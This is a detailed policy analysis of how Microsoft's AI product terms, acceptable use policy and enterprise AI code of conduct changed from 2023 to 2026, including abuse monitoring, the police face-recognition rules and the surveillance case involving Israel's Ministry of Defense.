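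The other case involved an actual customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft continued to provide other services to the ministry. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

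Smith said that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The Acceptable Use Policy has no entry on surveillance, so the relevant rule for the storage is probably its ban on violating the rights of others. For the AI services, the Code's ban on ongoing surveillance without consent is a closer fit.

Journalists uncovered this case, and Microsoft investigated it through its own business records, without reading the ministry's content. Abuse monitoring covers a model's inputs and outputs, so it would not have detected recordings held in ordinary storage.

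It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Microsoft reports that its security response center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Malicious use and CBRN risks were among the most frequent subjects. But these are reports of possible problems with Microsoft's products, and 28 percent of the cases were not vulnerabilities. In its account of monitoring and incident response, Microsoft does not say how many customers it warned, restricted or suspended, or how often it reversed a decision.

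## How have the terms changed since 2023?

Since 2023, Microsoft has turned its conditions for one restricted service, Azure OpenAI, into rules for nearly all its AI products. It has also stopped vetting every Azure OpenAI customer in advance and given itself broader rights to check what customers do. Microsoft lists most of the revisions in its change logs, but it labels some substantial ones as clarifications and omits others.

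### From one service to all generative AI

Azure OpenAI had its own terms in the Azure chapter by early 2023. The change log in the January edition of Microsoft's *Product Terms* (2024) goes back to February 2023. It lists updates to the Azure OpenAI terms in April and May 2023 but not their introduction, so Microsoft probably added them before February.

On 1 April 2023, Microsoft added a clause to the Universal License Terms for other online services that incorporate Azure OpenAI. On 1 October, it added terms for all its generative AI products, along with new definitions. These terms appear to be the start of the present Generative AI Services section. Microsoft also added its copyright commitment that day and extended it to Azure OpenAI on 1 December.

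Microsoft listed abuse monitoring in its 2025 safety framework, but the practice dates from at least 2023. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit that November, Microsoft wrote that it monitored Azure OpenAI for recurring content or behavior that might violate its code of conduct or product terms, and that it stored all prompts and outputs for up to thirty days to do so. Customers could turn monitoring off only if they met Microsoft's eligibility criteria and attested that they would restrict their use to specific purposes.

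### When every customer had to register

In January 2024, all of Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4, was a Limited Access Service. Under Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, a predecessor of today's Code, only "approved enterprise customers and partners" could use the service, and only for the use cases they had declared when they applied. For example, a retailer that had registered a support agent would have broken the code by using the same model to write advertisements.

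Under the January 2024 terms, Microsoft could limit a customer's access if it had a reasonable basis to believe that the customer's use was inconsistent with the registration form.

Microsoft's *Product Terms* for August 2024 still included all of Azure OpenAI on the Limited Access list. By April 2025, when Microsoft published version 2.0 of the current Code, it had dropped both the statement that Azure OpenAI requires registration and the limit to declared use cases. Microsoft therefore probably ended general registration between those dates.

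A copy of the old code saved in November 2024 still has the registration requirement, but the text is probably older. It includes a police rule from May 2024 and uses a title that Microsoft had replaced in the Product Terms by August.

Microsoft now requires registration only for designated services and models and for changes to the standard safeguards. Previously, each customer stated its purpose on a registration form, and Microsoft could compare that with the actual use. It now has to infer most customers' purposes from their prompts. But applicants could lie on the form, and reviewing every customer would have become harder as the service grew.

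### Changes in 2024 that went beyond clarity

The January 2024 terms prohibited customers from using a generative AI service or its output to create or improve "a similar or competing product or service", even indirectly. Taken literally, this would have barred a software firm from using a GPT model to help write a rival to Microsoft Excel.

On 1 June 2024, Microsoft updated the section, in its words, "for clarity on Training content limitations". Under the new wording, customers could not generate output "for the express purpose" of training AI models that do much the same job as a Microsoft AI service. This substantially relaxed the restrictions, leaving a ban aimed mainly at distillation. Microsoft kept the older, broader wording for its speech, vision and other specialized AI services.

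The June text still referred customers to the registration form to find out what fine-tuning Microsoft allowed. On 1 August, Microsoft moved those permissions into the Azure terms. Microsoft may have done this to prepare for ending general registration, since customers who never filled in the form would need to find the rules elsewhere.

Microsoft made at least two other changes between January and August 2024 that its log does not mention:

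- It dropped debugging as a reason for storing prompts and outputs, which left only the monitoring and prevention of abuse. This was a real gain in privacy for customers.
- It began calling the Azure OpenAI code the "Microsoft Generative AI Services Code of Conduct". This was only a change of name, because the January terms already applied the code to all of Microsoft's generative AI services.

### The police rule

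Microsoft caused some confusion on 1 May 2024 when it added two rules on police to the Azure OpenAI code of conduct. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Bans US Police Departments From Using Enterprise AI Tool*, TechCrunch first reported that one rule barred US police departments from the whole service, including models that analyze only text or speech. The other rule barred police anywhere in the world from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras.

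Microsoft soon corrected the first rule. *Microsoft draws the line for facial recognition* (Çıtak, 2024) reported on 3 May that Microsoft had first stated a ban on the whole service and then clarified that it covered only face recognition. TechCrunch also revised its story, and the later version, quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft bans US police departments from using enterprise AI tool*, says Microsoft "reaffirmed" an existing ban.

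For a day or two, a US police department that used Azure OpenAI to summarize witness statements appeared to be breaking the Code. A similar mistake in the Code could cause more trouble today, because Microsoft now expressly requires customers to follow the latest version.

The corrected rules added less than the headlines suggested. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* notes that the earlier code already prohibited "any user", including US police, from identifying people by their faces. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* describes the camera rule as an extension from US police to police worldwide, but the earlier ban on "any user" had no geographic limit.

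The new rules did change the exceptions. The code let Microsoft approve some face identification for media, entertainment and accessibility, but the new rules had no such exception for police. Microsoft declined to tell The Register why it had revised the rules, according to TechRadar.

The 2024 rule covered any US police department. In version 2.0 of the current Code, the rule covers only "a state or local police department in the United States", which appears to leave out federal forces such as the Capitol Police. The broader ban in the Azure chapter still covers them.

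### One code for all AI services

On 26 February 2025, Microsoft merged its codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech into version 1.0 of the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Version 2.0 followed on 1 April, adding the section on autonomous systems and adopting the Product Terms' definition of Microsoft AI Services. A copy of the Code saved in July 2025 lists no later version.

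The 2024 Azure OpenAI code had no rules written specifically for agents. Microsoft also revised the general duties and restrictions in version 2.0 to cover applications that act autonomously. The older code required human oversight of consequential "decisions", while version 2.0 requires it for decisions and actions. An agent that cuts off someone's electricity without anyone checking now clearly falls under the rule, even if its operator argues that it was only carrying out someone else's decision.

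Microsoft's document history describes version 1.0 as a consolidation that removed redundancies. The introduction to the Code says the Code differs from the earlier codes "in structure and phrasing". However, the 2024 Azure OpenAI code and version 2.0 also differ in substance in several ways. Microsoft may have made some of these changes in versions between the two.

Many rules became stricter. The older code required customers to take its precautions "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". Version 2.0 drops this qualification from most duties and adds duties to disclose the use of AI, secure access to the service, and provide privacy notices. Azure OpenAI customers also became subject to bans on scraping faces, predicting crime from someone's personality, and simulating politicians. Some of these bans may come from the old face and speech codes.

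Other rules became looser. The older code banned chatbots "used for companionship purposes", whereas version 2.0 bans only erotic and romantic ones. Companies can now offer other AI companions if they follow the remaining rules. Microsoft also dropped its ban on chatbots that claim special wisdom or insight without being clearly labeled as entertainment.

The change to the rules on manipulation may matter more for safety. The older code banned all subliminal techniques. It also banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Version 2.0 still bans deception, but it bans subliminal techniques only if the customer intends to manipulate someone in a harmful way. It has no general ban on manipulation that is neither deceptive nor subliminal.

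The 2024 Code fairly clearly prohibited, for example, a sales agent designed to wear down ordinary adults with guilt and constant pressure. Under version 2.0, Microsoft would have to rely on the general ban on harm or show that the agent exploited someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. In its 2026 safety framework, Microsoft cites the Code, which it had already narrowed in this respect, as its concrete measure against harmful manipulation.

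### Wider coverage in the Product Terms

Microsoft broadened the Product Terms too. In August 2024, the responsible-use clause covered only generative AI services. Microsoft had defined a wider category, Microsoft AI Services, by April 2025, when version 2.0 of the Code used that definition. Microsoft also extended its right to store and review prompts from Azure OpenAI to all the models it sells through Foundry, probably by January 2026, when it was already calling them "Azure Direct Models".

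Some of the changes favored customers. In 2024, Microsoft promised not to use customers' prompts and outputs to train the foundation models in Azure OpenAI. By August 2026, it had extended the promise to any generative AI foundation model, unless the customer instructs otherwise.

Microsoft also removed a general clause in which customers agreed that generative AI services might process their data outside their region. Customers who meet the conditions of the expanded copyright commitment no longer have to defend Microsoft against intellectual property claims over their output.

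### The revisions of 2026

Microsoft made most of its 2026 changes to AI use between April and August. The table shows the main ones.

| Date | Part of the Product Terms | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Universal License Terms and Azure chapter | Renamed Azure AI Foundry as Microsoft Foundry and clarified the licensing of open-license models sold by Azure |
| 1 April | Azure chapter | Added guardrails for high-risk content to the Limited Access list |
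| 1 May | Responsible-use passage | Added the use of automated classifiers |
| 1 June | Azure chapter | Expressly applied the Code to third-party models in Foundry; moved model-specific terms to a documentation page |
| 15 June | Acceptable Use Policy | Updated "for clarity" |
| 1 July | Responsible-use passage | "Minor update for clarity" |
| 1 August | Responsible-use passage | "Minor update for clarity" |
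| 15 November | Responsible-use passage | Clarified the terms for Output Content and third-party examples |

The May clause gave Microsoft an explicit right to screen all Microsoft AI Services. Microsoft was already using automated screening on Azure OpenAI prompts and outputs in 2023.

The 2024 terms for third-party models did not mention the Code and left the use of each model to its own license. Yet when Microsoft described the June change for these models, it wrote that it had "added that their use is still subject to" the Code, which suggests continuity. Microsoft had turned its content filters on by default for Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023, so its technical safeguards covered some third-party models well before its contract expressly applied the conduct rules to them.

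In the same update, Microsoft replaced what it called a "laundry list" of model makers' terms with a link to a documentation page. Microsoft can now change those terms without publishing a new edition of the Product Terms, so customers who read only the change log could miss a new restriction on a model they use.

Microsoft renamed Azure Direct Models in June, a purely cosmetic change. In August, the Universal License Terms still used the old name in the clause on training data, but a court seems very unlikely to attach any importance to this.

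### Did the June policy only add clarity?

The Acceptable Use Policy had eight entries in January 2024 and twelve in August 2026. Microsoft's log lists only one revision of the policy between November 2025 and November 2026, the one "for clarity" on 15 June. Some of the differences could date from before that period, but together they go well beyond clarity:

- The bans on scraping data and extracting model weights used to cover only generative AI services. They now cover every online service.
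- Customers could previously mine cryptocurrency with Microsoft's written approval, but the new policy has no such exception.
- Customers may not try to get around the limits Microsoft sets on its programming interfaces.
- Customers may not use an online service "to replicate product functionality".

The last of these is the hardest to interpret, because the policy doesn't specify which products it refers to. If it refers to all of Microsoft's products, the software firm building a rival to Excel may again be breaking the terms. Microsoft would then have brought back much of the restriction it removed in June 2024.

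In May 2026, Microsoft added a similar rule for its Office applications that prohibits customers from using output from bots and similar automation to train AI models or replicate product functionality. Microsoft said this rule did "not change permitted use". The broader entry may also be aimed at bots that copy a product by operating it, and not at companies that use an AI model to write competing software. Microsoft could make the entry much clearer by limiting it to such bots.

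### The responsible-use passage

Microsoft's log does not show which words it changed in the "minor" updates of July and August. At least one difference between the August 2024 and August 2026 versions could matter. In 2024, Microsoft could restrict access if it reasonably believed that the output itself, or the customer's use of the service or the output, broke the rules. By August 2026, the test was whether "Customer's use of a Microsoft AI Service or Output Content violates" them.

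The newer wording is ambiguous. It could mean that either the customer's use or the output itself can violate the terms, as before, or that only the customer's use of the service or of its output can. If the retailer's agent produces an unprovoked racist insult and the retailer's own filter blocks it before the shopper sees it, Microsoft could restrict the agent under the first reading because of the output alone. Under the second, the retailer would have a good defense because it never used the insult.

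The November revision may have settled this, since Microsoft says it clarified the terms for Output Content. The "third-party examples" in the same log entry are probably the agent templates, instructions and code samples that other companies offer through Microsoft. The August text already classed these as Non-Microsoft Products. It also made customers responsible for any agent they build from Microsoft's own templates, so a retailer that copies a flawed template is responsible for the resulting agent, whether Microsoft or another company wrote the template.
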